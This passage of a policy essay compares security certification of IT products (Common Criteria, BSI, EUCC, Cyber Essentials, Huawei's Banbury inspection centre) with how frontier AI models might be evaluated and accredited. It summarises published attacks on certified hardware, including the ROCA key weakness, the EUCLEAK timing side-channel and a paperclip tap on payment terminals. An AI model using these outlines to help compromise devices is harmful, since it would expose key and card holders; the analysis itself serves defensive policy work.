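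These levels indicate how deeply a product was evaluated, not how secure it is. For example, the Dutch company Fox-IT sells a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The Common Criteria list for June 2024 includes two valid certificates for the same model, one from Singapore at EAL4+ and one from the Netherlands at EAL7+, because the Dutch evaluation went deeper. Microsoft's database software SQL Server 2022 received a certificate at EAL4+ in 2023 and another, for a later version, at EAL2+ in 2024. The lower level is not evidence that Microsoft had made the product less secure.

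Only 85 of the 1,472 products Anderson counted in 2020 were at EAL6 or above. A data diode is a good candidate for EAL7 because it does only one thing, which its designers can describe completely. For most commercial products, EAL4 is the highest level in common use.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the time and cost of evaluations in *Information Assurance* (2006). Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Smith reads GAO's figures for EAL4 as ranging from $150,000 and nine months to $350,000 and 25 months. Ten of the 18 federal agencies that bought evaluated products complained that the approved list lacked the latest versions. These figures are 20 years old, but certification was still expensive in 2020, when Anderson wrote that a start-up selling specialised encryption hardware would have to spend several million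 euros and several years on it.

According to the BSI, most vendors have their product evaluated while they are still developing it, so the certificate is almost always ready before the product goes on sale. This suits a company that plans a release far in advance and knows what it will contain.

### Germany, Britain and the United States

The countries that developed the Common Criteria have since diverged. Germany still issues many certificates, and the one for genuscreen has the serial number 1194. According to Anderson, German evaluations have a reputation for being almost impossibly difficult and can cost three times as much as Hungarian ones. Vendors still apply for them, partly because laws or industry rules require certificates for products such as smartcards and electronic signature devices. The Orange Book never had this kind of commercial demand. A certification body that handles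 many products also has more past cases to compare a new report against.

Britain stopped issuing certificates on 1 October 2019. NCSC's *Common Criteria* explains that few British vendors or customers wanted them and that evaluating single products was becoming less relevant to overall security. The agency decided it had better uses for its resources. Britain still recognises other countries' certificates, so its buyers can benefit from German evaluations without paying for them, but only while other countries continue to certify products. The NCSC has since supported a different kind of testing, in which approved facilities describe how well a product performed instead of passing or failing it.

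The United States kept its scheme but narrowed it. In 2014 the successor to the Orange Book centre announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. American evaluations now check tightly specified functions using prescribed tests, and jointly written protection profiles have largely replaced assurance levels. Every firewall undergoes the same tests, so buyers can compare the results. But a laboratory with a fixed list of tests has little reason to look for unexpected flaws. A profile can also set requirements that have little to do with security. Anderson's example is certified fax machines, which behave as one would expect a fax machine to but do not encrypt faxes. American certificates may also expire sooner. In the sec-certs database, two American certificates from September 2019 were archived after two years, while a German one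 from the same month stayed current for five.

These national differences should matter less within the EU in future, because the European Commission has created a common scheme, the EUCC, which builds on the older European recognition agreement. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high". Under Article 4 of the regulation (as reproduced by Glama), the level depends on how thoroughly the laboratory searched for vulnerabilities. genuscreen's evaluation was thorough enough for "high". Private companies such as atsec also offer EUCC certification, so vendors don't always have to go to a state agency. Certification bodies can use older versions of the Common Criteria until the end of 2027 (European Commission, 2025).

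The BSI has added a fast-track certification (Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung) for vendors who cannot wait for a full evaluation. The laboratory works within a fixed amount of time, reads much less documentation, and concentrates on checking the vendor's claims and trying to break the product. Anderson describes a similar approach at a laboratory that American insurers set up in 1894, where evaluators spend a fixed amount of effort looking for flaws in products such as locks and alarms. A fixed limit makes the cost predictable, but the laboratory may run out of time before it finds a flaw that a patient attacker would discover.

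### The same steps for a frontier model

Most of genuscreen's path to a certificate has no equivalent yet for frontier models.

| Step | genuscreen 8.0 | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Security claim | Vendor's written security target | No agreed equivalent |
| Common requirements | Protection profile, optional | Some shared tests, but no agreed pass mark |
| Testing | Private laboratory recognised by the BSI | AISI, CAISI and others test models themselves |
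| Review | BSI approves the laboratory's report | No separate state reviewer |
| Certificate | One version, valid for five years | None from AISI or CAISI |
| Recognition abroad | European and worldwide agreements | No certificates to recognise |
| Maintenance | Analysis of changes and partial retest | New tests, but no agreed rule on when to repeat them |

Testing is the part of product certification that most resembles AI evaluation. AISI and CAISI test models with their own staff, as the NSA's centre did with products in the 1980s, and could face similar queues if they had to examine every new model. Private laboratories would add capacity, but somebody would have to accredit them and check their reports, as the BSI does.

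AI evaluators could use the idea behind the assurance levels without issuing certificates, by stating how many days they spent on a model, whether they could switch off the developer's filters and whether they had access to the model's internal workings. Readers would then know how much weight to give a finding that the model could not perform a dangerous task. They would have to remember that these details, like an EAL4 rating, describe the examination and not the model.

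The written security claim is much harder to reproduce for AI. genua could describe what its firewall should do and assume that it would stand in a locked room. The developer of a public chatbot cannot assume similar protection, because some of its users will be attackers. It could still make a narrow claim, for example that its safeguards will withstand a skilled person who spends a week trying to get instructions for a particular type of weapon. Such a claim would cover only one danger, but a laboratory could test it, much as secuvera tested genuscreen against a moderately capable attacker. The Orange Book's history suggests that the claim should come with worked examples of what counts as a failure. Without them, developers and evaluators would probably argue about the meaning of "instructions" as their predecessors argued about "named objects".

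Closed AI models also lack a fixed version to certify. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check its fingerprint, just as genua's customers can check the fingerprint of their product, but users of a closed model cannot. An evaluator also needs to identify more than the model's parameters, because the developer can change the filters, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation or the tools that the model may use. Any of these changes could affect how the system responds to a dangerous request.

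Maintenance is difficult for the same reason. genua could list what each patch changed, and secuvera could choose which tests to repeat. An AI evaluator cannot rely on such a list because further training can have side effects, so it may have to repeat the whole evaluation. *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSET, recommended that US agencies establish processes for retesting AI systems as they change. But if an evaluation body took as long as the BSI did with genuscreen's patches, the developer might already have replaced the model. Software such as Inspect could repeat many of the tests automatically, but people would still have to look for dangers the old tests did not cover.

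## What certificates missed and what they improved

Laboratories can also miss dangers they were looking for. Researchers have found serious flaws in payment terminals and smartcard chips that had passed demanding evaluations, and one flaw went unnoticed for 14 years. A much simpler British certificate, Cyber Essentials, seems to have done some good, although the evidence is weaker than ministers have claimed.

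### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

RSA is a common method for encrypting data and signing documents digitally. The owner of an RSA key keeps two large prime numbers secret and publishes their product. Anyone who could find the primes from the published number could read the owner's messages and forge their signature. Finding the primes takes impractically long if they are random and large enough.

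In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organisations found that some chips from the German manufacturer Infineon produced primes that were far from random. Infineon's software calculated each prime as k × M + (65537^a mod M), where M was a fixed product of small primes and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. An attacker therefore only had to find k and a, which are much smaller than the prime. The flaw became known as ROCA, short for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", after a technique for reconstructing a secret number from partial knowledge of it.

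The attacker needed only the public key and could work from anywhere. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated in *ROCA* that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80 in rented computing time, and breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000. They found about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or even a thousand times higher.

Certified devices had been among those affected since at least 2012. Some held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+, and some had passed FIPS 140-2, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. According to *ROCA Blaming Infineon is the easy way out* (2017), a post by the security company RSA, the EAL5+ certificate covered both the chip and its built-in software. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw through a statistical pattern in a large number of smartcard keys they had collected for an earlier project. They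 did not take a chip apart or read its code, and a laboratory could have run the same comparison.

Estonia faced the problem nationally, because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and log in to public services. An Ars Technica report cited in RSA's post put the number of affected cards at 750,000. Anyone who calculated a card's private key could have signed a contract in the holder's name. The government eventually suspended the digital certificates on the affected cards until people updated them. An article also called *ROCA* (2017) reported that state officials had seen no evidence of identity theft, so the known damage was mostly the cost and disruption of replacing the keys.

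### EUCLEAK, after about 80 evaluations

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French security company, disclosed another flaw in Infineon's chips. It was in their implementation of ECDSA, a different signature method. For every signature, the chip picks a new secret number and calculates its inverse using a version of Euclid's method of repeated division. On Infineon's chips, the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Someone with a probe and an oscilloscope could time the steps from the chip's faint electromagnetic signal, reconstruct the secret number and calculate the owner's permanent key from it. Infineon had tried to disguise the secret number by multiplying it by a random one, but the random number was too small.

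*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) estimates that the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Those evaluations covered 19 chip models, and the BSI issued most of the certificates. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity at login. The chips are also common in passports, cars and cryptocurrency wallets, though Roche did not test any of these.

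EUCLEAK was less dangerous than ROCA because the attacker had to get hold of the device, open it and hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes. According to NinjaLab, people were still safer using an affected key than no key, since such keys mainly protect against phishing. But the flaw was harder to repair. Nobody can update the software on a YubiKey or most other devices with these chips, so the vulnerable ones will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

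When Roche published the attack, Infineon had a repaired version of its software, but as far as Roche knew, it had not yet passed an evaluation. The BSI later issued three new certificates for chips with updated software and established that the German identity card was not vulnerable. When heise online asked the agency how customers would find out about affected products, a spokesperson replied that manufacturers inform their own customers where necessary (*EUCLEAK*). A certified chip may pass through several companies before it reaches the public, so the owner of the finished device could easily never hear about the problem.

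### A paperclip and two payment terminals

Discovering ROCA and EUCLEAK took specialist knowledge, but an earlier attack on British payment terminals required much simpler equipment. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two models of PIN-entry terminal, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each.

Both terminals exchanged the PIN and the card's details with the card unencrypted. Anyone who tapped that connection could copy the card's magnetic strip and use the copy to withdraw money. The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for optional extras, and a bent paperclip pushed through a hole in the compartment wall reached the wire carrying the data. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a hole less than a millimetre wide and inserted a needle. They repeated the paperclip attack in a London shop for the BBC programme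 *Newsnight*, and the terminal's tamper detection did not trigger.

Visa had approved both models under rules that required a terminal to meet at least one of four requirements. One was that inserting a device to steal PINs should take more than ten hours. Neither terminal met any of the four. The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation.

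Drimer and colleagues asked GCHQ, which was then responsible for British certificates, how this could have happened. GCHQ replied that the terminal had been "evaluated" under the Common Criteria but not "certified", so no certification body had supervised the work. APACS had approved the terminal based on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. GCHQ would have objected to a false claim of certification, but it let anyone use the word "evaluated". APACS denied that the evaluation was defective, said that tampering was harder than the researchers described, and kept the terminals in use.

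### Scope, skill or incentives

Sometimes the flaw lies outside the part of the product that the laboratory examined. The best evidence comes from hardware security modules, the hardened computers in which banks keep their cryptographic keys. Anderson, in *Assurance and Sustainability*, points out that some certified modules were open to attack through the commands they accepted. He adds that vendors tend to choose a scope they can easily satisfy, such as the start-up code without most of the operating system. Similarly, a certified smartcard used for electronic signatures signs whatever the computer sends it. The computer is outside the scope of the certificate, so a virus can obtain a valid signature on a document the card's owner has never seen.

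EUCLEAK is better evidence that laboratories miss flaws. Infineon knew about this kind of attack, because it had tried to disguise the secret number, and the laboratories could read the source code, which Roche could not. Many of the 80 evaluations concerned successive versions of the same chips, so they gave fewer than 80 separate chances to find the flaw. An evaluator had little reason to recheck mathematics that several earlier evaluators had accepted.

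ROCA falls between these two explanations. The certificate covered the key-generation software, which suggests the evaluators should have noticed the pattern. But the Common Criteria do not cover the strength of cryptographic algorithms, and a laboratory might have thought a mathematical weakness in the primes was somebody else's responsibility.

The third explanation is that the vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it. Drimer and colleagues argue that vendors pick the laboratory that will charge least and cause least trouble, which starts a "race to the bottom". Certification bodies are supposed to prevent this, but Drimer and colleagues knew of none that had withdrawn a laboratory's licence. Anderson had still heard of no such case 12 years later. He also reports that Spain and Hungary let laboratories treat vendors leniently, and that officials cannot mention this in public without causing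 a diplomatic incident.

This evidence makes the incentive problem credible, but it does not directly prove that laboratories chosen by vendors miss more flaws. The payment terminals are the strongest case, since they failed requirements that could be tested with a paperclip. But Drimer and colleagues offer another possible cause. They think a thin circuit hidden in the card slot could defeat any cheap terminal, so the laboratories may have been judging products against a standard that none could meet. The incentive explanation also fits EUCLEAK poorly, because the BSI, which is known for its strictness, issued most of the chips' certificates.

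Comparing many certificates could help settle the matter. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) trained software to match Common Criteria certificates with entries in the US government's vulnerability database, and identified security requirements associated with fewer and less severe flaws. The same method could show whether some laboratories or countries do better than others, though it would have to allow for the extra attention researchers give to widely used products. It could not show how many flaws certification prevents, because flaws that laboratories find before release do not normally appear in a public database. A list of famous failures such as ROCA has the same limitation.

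Janovsky and colleagues also found it difficult to tell which certified products a known flaw affects, because the information is scattered across tens of thousands of documents. Many certified products contain other certified products. A passport maker, for example, may put its own software on a certified chip and rely on the chip's certificate for part of its own. A later paper from the same group, *Chain of trust* (2024), traced these connections automatically, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. It found that nearly all references from one certificate to another reflect a real dependency, and that such references are especially common among smartcards. A flaw in one chip can therefore undermine the certificates of products whose makers did not write the faulty code.

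### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in June 2014, certifies organisations instead of products. It is meant to stop only common attacks from the internet, which take little skill and use widely available tools. An applicant must have firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which account, malware protection, and up-to-date security patches. For the basic certificate, the organisation fills in a questionnaire, which its board signs and an assessor checks. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests on a sample of the organisation's computers. Organisations must renew their certificates every year.

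Some government contracts require the certificate, especially those that involve personal information, and this has been the main reason for the scheme's growth. In a survey for DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), 35 per cent of users said government contracts were their main reason for first becoming certified. Assessors issued about 500 certificates in January 2017 and more than 3,500 in February 2024. But only about 31,000 organisations held one by then, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The scheme has reached large companies much better than the small ones that are least likely to have their own security staff.

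| Size of business | Share of basic certificates | Share of UK businesses of this size with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | 35% | 0.2% |
| 10–49 staff | 34% | 3.8% |
| 50–249 staff | 20% | 12.6% |
| 250 or more staff | 11% | 30.8% |

The most direct test of the five controls is *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues. They randomly sampled 200 known vulnerabilities from the two years before 2015 and studied the computer systems of four British firms, including a hotel and a web developer. Of the vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop an attacker from exploiting each of these. They concluded that the controls would fully deal with 95 (69 per cent), partly deal with 40 (29 per cent) and leave two completely open.

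These are good results for such a short list, and the most useful control was installing patches. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of earlier studies, also ranked prompt patching as the second most effective measure, after reducing the number of systems that an attacker can reach. But Such and colleagues assumed that the firms would apply the controls almost perfectly, and they observed no real attacks. The choice of vulnerabilities probably helped too, because many flaws on a public list already have a patch, and a rule about installing patches is bound to do well against those. Their study did not cover phishing or attacks by employees.

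DSIT's evaluation, citing an earlier report by Such and colleagues, says the controls mitigate 99 per cent of internet-originating vulnerabilities. This figure seems to include partly mitigated vulnerabilities as well as fully mitigated ones. Of the 40 that were partly mitigated, 38 depended on a software maker releasing a patch, and an organisation would be exposed until the patch was released.

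The evaluation was mainly a survey of 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never taken part. Most users were enthusiastic, and 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, and the evaluators suspected that both groups were overconfident. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have introduced the controls anyway, so organisations that sign up may already be unusually careful.

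The evaluators did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks, because attacks are rare and victims often do not disclose them. They considered surveying the same organisations before and after certification, which would have reduced the selection problem, but chose to compare users with non-users because it was quicker.

The insurance figures at least concern real losses. In October 2024, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited the 92 per cent difference in claims and said the government "can now prove" the scheme works, according to *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. An earlier version of the figure, 80 per cent, was based on claims from 2022 and compared certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

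Using the same policy makes the comparison fairer, but the two groups still differ. Many smaller organisations receive the insurance free with their certificate, and some may forget they have it, whereas a firm that buys a policy separately has probably thought about when it would claim. The free cover is also capped at £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, the company that runs the scheme. A certified company with a large loss might turn to another insurer, and its claim would then be missing from the figures. As in the survey, careful organisations are also more likely to get certified. The 92 per cent difference may be too large for these biases to explain fully, but it does not prove that certification reduces claims.

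Some certified organisations have suffered serious attacks. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis, examined every question and test in the scheme, surveyed large organisations and interviewed a former assessor. It concluded that neither level was good enough for a buyer to use as independent assurance of a supplier's security, and that both had problems in large organisations. This is compatible with the results of Such and colleagues, because the five controls can be worth having even if a certificate is poor evidence that a company with thousands of computers has applied them everywhere.

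### Whether to certify AI models

Buyers of AI, like buyers of firewalls, have difficulty judging quality. A hospital cannot easily test whether a chatbot's safeguards work, so a developer that pays for good ones may lose business to one that does not. Cyber Essentials suggests that a certificate can help if public buyers ask for it. They can require one in a contract without understanding the technology in detail.

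Certificates can shield companies from blame. Drimer and colleagues mention a court case in which expert witnesses from the banking industry relied on a payment terminal being "certified". An AI developer could make a similar argument if somebody used its model to plan an attack. Certification may also keep out competitors, because established companies can afford a long evaluation more easily than new ones can. Frontier AI already has only a few suppliers.

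For now, a general certificate that a model is "safe" would therefore help developers more than the public. An evaluator could more easily defend a dated statement that makes one narrow claim about one version of the model, such as that its safeguards withstood a skilled attacker for a week. The evaluator would also have to list what nobody tested, because readers of a certificate tend to overlook what it doesn't cover.

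AI evaluation bodies should also decide how developers may describe an evaluation. The public could easily take "evaluated by AISI" to mean that AISI approved the model, just as "Common Criteria evaluated" made a payment terminal sound certified. Drimer and colleagues wanted certification bodies to register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and act against anyone who misused it. AISI could achieve much the same by publishing a short summary of each evaluation and requiring developers to link to it whenever they mention the evaluation.

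Such statements would need an expiry date, but a fixed period would not be enough. The annual renewal of Cyber Essentials suits an office network better than a model whose developer may change it several times a year. A new version should trigger at least a partial retest, and so should a new way of getting round the model's safeguards. Similarly, a bank vault certified to resist attack for ten minutes may now give way much sooner to a modern angle grinder. Anderson reports that insurers' laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, while American ones seem reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. An AI evaluator would need clear authority to withdraw a statement, and preferably legal protection for doing so.

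Somebody would also have to track products that build on a certified model. Many companies adapt another developer's model for their own customers, much as passport makers use Infineon's chips. If an evaluator withdrew its statement about the original model, those companies and their customers would need to know. A public register of which products use which model would be much easier to set up at the start than to reconstruct later, as Janovsky and colleagues had to do for Common Criteria products.

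### Accrediting private AI evaluators

The British government wants the country's private AI testing industry to grow. In 2025 it published a roadmap for independent AI assurance, announced an £11 million fund for new testing methods, and estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan to certify such firms against requirements that AISI had helped to set avoids part of the incentive problem. It starts with government buyers of AI for critical infrastructure, who would have good reason to choose a strict evaluator because they would suffer if the system failed. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want certification to help British assurance firms win private contracts. If a developer is the customer, it could choose the most lenient firm on the list.

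Asking AISI both to promote an industry and to set its standards is also risky. The US Federal Aviation Administration came to see its job partly as supporting Boeing, according to Anderson, and let the company's engineers take over much of its safety certification. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes then killed 346 people. A faulty design and poor safety analysis also contributed, but the agency afterwards resumed checking each new aircraft itself.

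The simplest remedy is for the developer to pay a fee to the accreditation or evaluation body, which then picks the laboratory. Payment by the examined company does not necessarily make an examination unreliable, and Huawei paid for the British centre that examined its equipment, but the company should not be able to replace an examiner it dislikes. This works only if there are enough competent laboratories to choose from. In a field this young, many will also have done business with the developers or hope to.

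Drimer and colleagues proposed a way to check the laboratories as well. Anyone who found a flaw in an evaluated product would receive a reward; they suggested $10,000 for EAL3 and $100,000 for EAL4. The certification body would pay it, and so would lose money when the laboratories it supervised were careless. AI evaluators could offer similar rewards to people who disprove a published statement about a model's safeguards. Anyone claiming a reward would have to report the method privately first, especially if it produced instructions for a weapon.

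The accreditation body must also be willing to suspend a laboratory. Publishing the reasons for each suspension would make it harder for a developer to dismiss the decision as political, and would let other laboratories learn what went wrong. The Common Criteria's certification bodies apparently avoided suspending laboratories because they feared damaging confidence in the system. An AI accreditation body could reduce the temptation to do the same by having a second laboratory repeat a random sample of evaluations from scratch, without seeing the first report. This would cost more, but it might also catch mistakes that evaluators pass on to each other, as may have happened with EUCLEAK.

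### Basic rules for companies

Governments could also require certain practices from AI companies without certifying their models. A list of requirements like Cyber Essentials might require a developer to restrict access to its models' parameters, keep records of serious incidents, give outsiders an address for reporting flaws and tell evaluators about important changes. An assessor could check all of these without determining whether the model is dangerous.

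Such a list would have less evidence behind it than Cyber Essentials. Security specialists know that installing a patch fixes the vulnerability it was written for, whereas an incident log helps only if somebody reads it and acts. Frontier developers also face spies and well-funded criminals, whom Cyber Essentials was never meant to stop. For these developers, a short list could only be a minimum, and they would also need much more thorough inspections.

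Basic rules may be more effective for the thousands of ordinary organisations that use AI. Many will make the same few mistakes, such as giving an AI agent access to every file in the company or forgetting to switch off its account when a project ends. Public buyers could require suppliers to avoid these mistakes, as they already require firewalls and patches. If they recorded incidents from the start and introduced the requirement for some contracts earlier than for others, they would have better evidence on whether it works than Britain has after ten years of Cyber Essentials.

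## Getting access to a company's product

A vendor that wants a certificate gives the laboratory whatever it asks for. When a vendor has not applied for one, an agency that wants to examine its product needs another way to get access. Britain solved this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, by having the company pay for inspectors to examine its products.

### Huawei's inspectors in Banbury

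The British government has had to manage Huawei's presence in the country's phone networks since about 2003, when BT, the largest operator, was choosing suppliers for a new national network. Officials worried that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy on Britain or switch off its networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre and employed its staff. Commsrisk, a website on telecoms risks, calls it an "unusual arrangement" because Huawei paid for a centre that answered to the NCSC.

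According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, all of whom needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Clearance typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. One recruit failed to get clearance in 2018 and had to leave.

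The analysts read Huawei's source code in a secure building that both the British government and Huawei's headquarters had approved. Huawei was supposed to deliver software within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks. Its products contained too much code for anyone to read in full, so the analysts wrote tools to scan all of it. They also built copies of the operators' networks and tested the equipment in them. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and they completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. The operators helped set the priorities, but the NCSC approved the final programme.

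From 2012, HCSEC sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw threatened the whole country, HCSEC could withhold the details from Huawei while the operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

### The board and the auditors

In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the centre in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure*. The centre's staff were all Huawei employees, although its director had been a deputy director of GCHQ. According to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*, the committee thought a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to look as if it did. It wanted GCHQ to employ the staff or at least to supervise and audit their work.

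The government chose to supervise the centre. The National Security Adviser reviewed it, and the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) set out his conclusions that December. The staff remained Huawei employees, but GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior managers, and an Oversight Board began work in early 2014. GCHQ chaired the board, later through the NCSC's chief executive. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and BT and Vodafone had seats. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could decide if it failed, so Huawei could dispute a finding but not block it.

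Every year the board hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check that HCSEC was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for this audit, although Huawei's deputy chair had to agree to the choice of auditor. The auditors checked whether the centre controlled its own spending, hiring and purchasing, whether Huawei gave the centre what it asked for, and whether Huawei saw reports too early. They did not judge the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately.

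The auditors never had major concerns, but they found lapses. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators, after which HCSEC changed its software to prevent this. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes two more serious problems. The letter in which Huawei delegated control of money and staff to the centre's director expired in December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it. A contractual matter also limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. The inspectors' independence therefore depended partly on Huawei continuing to sign the necessary documents.

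The reports are better evidence of independence than the audits. The 2019, 2020 and 2021 reports all criticised Huawei's engineering, and the board, which included Huawei executives, agreed on each one unanimously.

### What the inspectors found

In its 2018 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board said for the first time that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. The next report explained why in unusual detail. HCSEC had examined the software of a 4G base station, which connects mobile phones to the network, and found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting connections. The copies came from four versions. If someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy.

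Huawei had reduced the 70 copies to six in a later version of the base station's software. But that version still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

The analysts also found code that looked safer than it was. Huawei required programmers to copy data using safe functions, which check that the data will fit into the space available. Programmers had written the names of safe functions, but instructions elsewhere in the code replaced some of them with unsafe ones. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

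The NCSC attributed these defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors", or secret ways in. This overstated the report's findings, because the NCSC had given an opinion only about the cause of the defects it knew of, and HCSEC could not yet show that the code it had read was the code running in British networks.

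### Whether the inspected code was the deployed code

Suppose a company makes an electronic door lock. Its source code contains one rule, which is to open the door if someone types the owner's PIN. An inspector reads the code and finds nothing wrong. But the lock cannot run source code, so one of the company's computers first translates it into a binary, a file of instructions for the lock's chip.

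A year earlier, the company's engineers had added a second rule for their own tests, so that typing 0000 always opened the door. They later deleted it. If an old copy of the file is still on the computer that translates the code, the finished lock may still open with 0000. The inspector would miss this even after reading the current code correctly.

She can find out by translating the source code herself and comparing the result with the binary in the lock. If the two match, she has read the right code. A mismatch may still be harmless, because some translation programs produce slightly different files each time. HCSEC therefore accepted small differences it could explain, and called the test "binary equivalence".

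HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed. Huawei's staff had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have provided it since 2017. HCSEC's inspectors, who were among the most closely supervised in the industry, therefore worked from incomplete code for roughly the first six years.

By 2018, HCSEC had matched one product, but no operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their equipment. The analysts found that, much as in the example of the lock, the machines Huawei used to build its software still held code from earlier products, and some of the translation programs were badly out of date. HCSEC matched eight builds in 2019, but the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that Huawei treated this as a special project for Britain, when a well-run company's builds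 would match routinely.

Britain's four operators also ran five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and HCSEC had to analyse each one.

### What the centre changed, and the 5G ban

HCSEC was good at getting individual flaws fixed. In 2020, Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported. It also worked with the operators to update or replace circuit boards that ran an obsolete operating system. They had done this for 17 per cent of the boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 per cent a year later, while 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life. The operators learned where their networks were weak and could plan around those weaknesses.

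The centre had much less effect on how Huawei wrote software. In 2010, British officials first asked the company to keep proper track of its code versions. HCSEC described the remaining problems in 2016, Huawei rejected its findings, and the analysts found the same problems again two years later. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the NCSC never saw a credible plan for the money. When Huawei repaired a serious flaw in its broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that switched off other protections. In 2020, the HCSEC Oversight Board still found no overall improvement.

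New American export rules, rather than these findings, seem to have led Britain to ban Huawei from its 5G networks. In January 2020, when the worst findings had been public for almost a year, the government still let operators use Huawei's equipment under certain conditions, including HCSEC's continued work. The United States then tightened its export rules, which forced Huawei to redesign products around new components. The NCSC feared that it and HCSEC could no longer provide enough assurance about some of the redesigned products. On 14 July, the government changed its mind and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027. American pressure on allies to exclude Huawei probably mattered too.

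The Oversight Board had no part in the decision, so the ban is poor evidence that the inspectors had found a backdoor or that inspection had failed.

The inspectors also had trouble buying testing tools because of American sanctions. HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was on the same US trade blacklist. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company so that it could continue its work.

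### The BSI's right to examine products

Germany's BSI Act allows the country's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, to examine IT products that are on the market or intended for it, and to hire outside experts to help. The BSI can demand the information it needs from the manufacturer, including technical details, and may tell the public if the manufacturer does not answer properly. It must let the manufacturer comment before it publishes its findings.

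This power does not depend on the manufacturer wanting anything from the German government. The BSI can also buy a router or phone from a shop without telling anyone, so it knows it is testing what customers use. HCSEC, by contrast, could read the source code but did not know whether that code was in the product. Ideally, an examiner would have both the source code and a product bought from a shop. But the BSI Act refers to information, and a manufacturer could dispute whether this includes all of its source code.

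The power is harder to use on a frontier model. The BSI cannot buy a closed model before release, and it is uncertain whether a German agency could force an American company to give it access to a model on servers in the United States. The law was already in force in the spring of 2026, when the German government could not get access to Anthropic's Mythos.

### AISI's 17 days without early access

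AISI has nothing like the BSI's power, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on developers' goodwill. That goodwill has let AISI test unreleased models, and the tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, partly because "they're American companies".

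The companies had reason to take a request seriously. In June, the Commerce Department had blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic had taken them offline for everyone. OpenAI then limited its next model to customers approved by the government. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this should not become "the long-term default", although the company complied.

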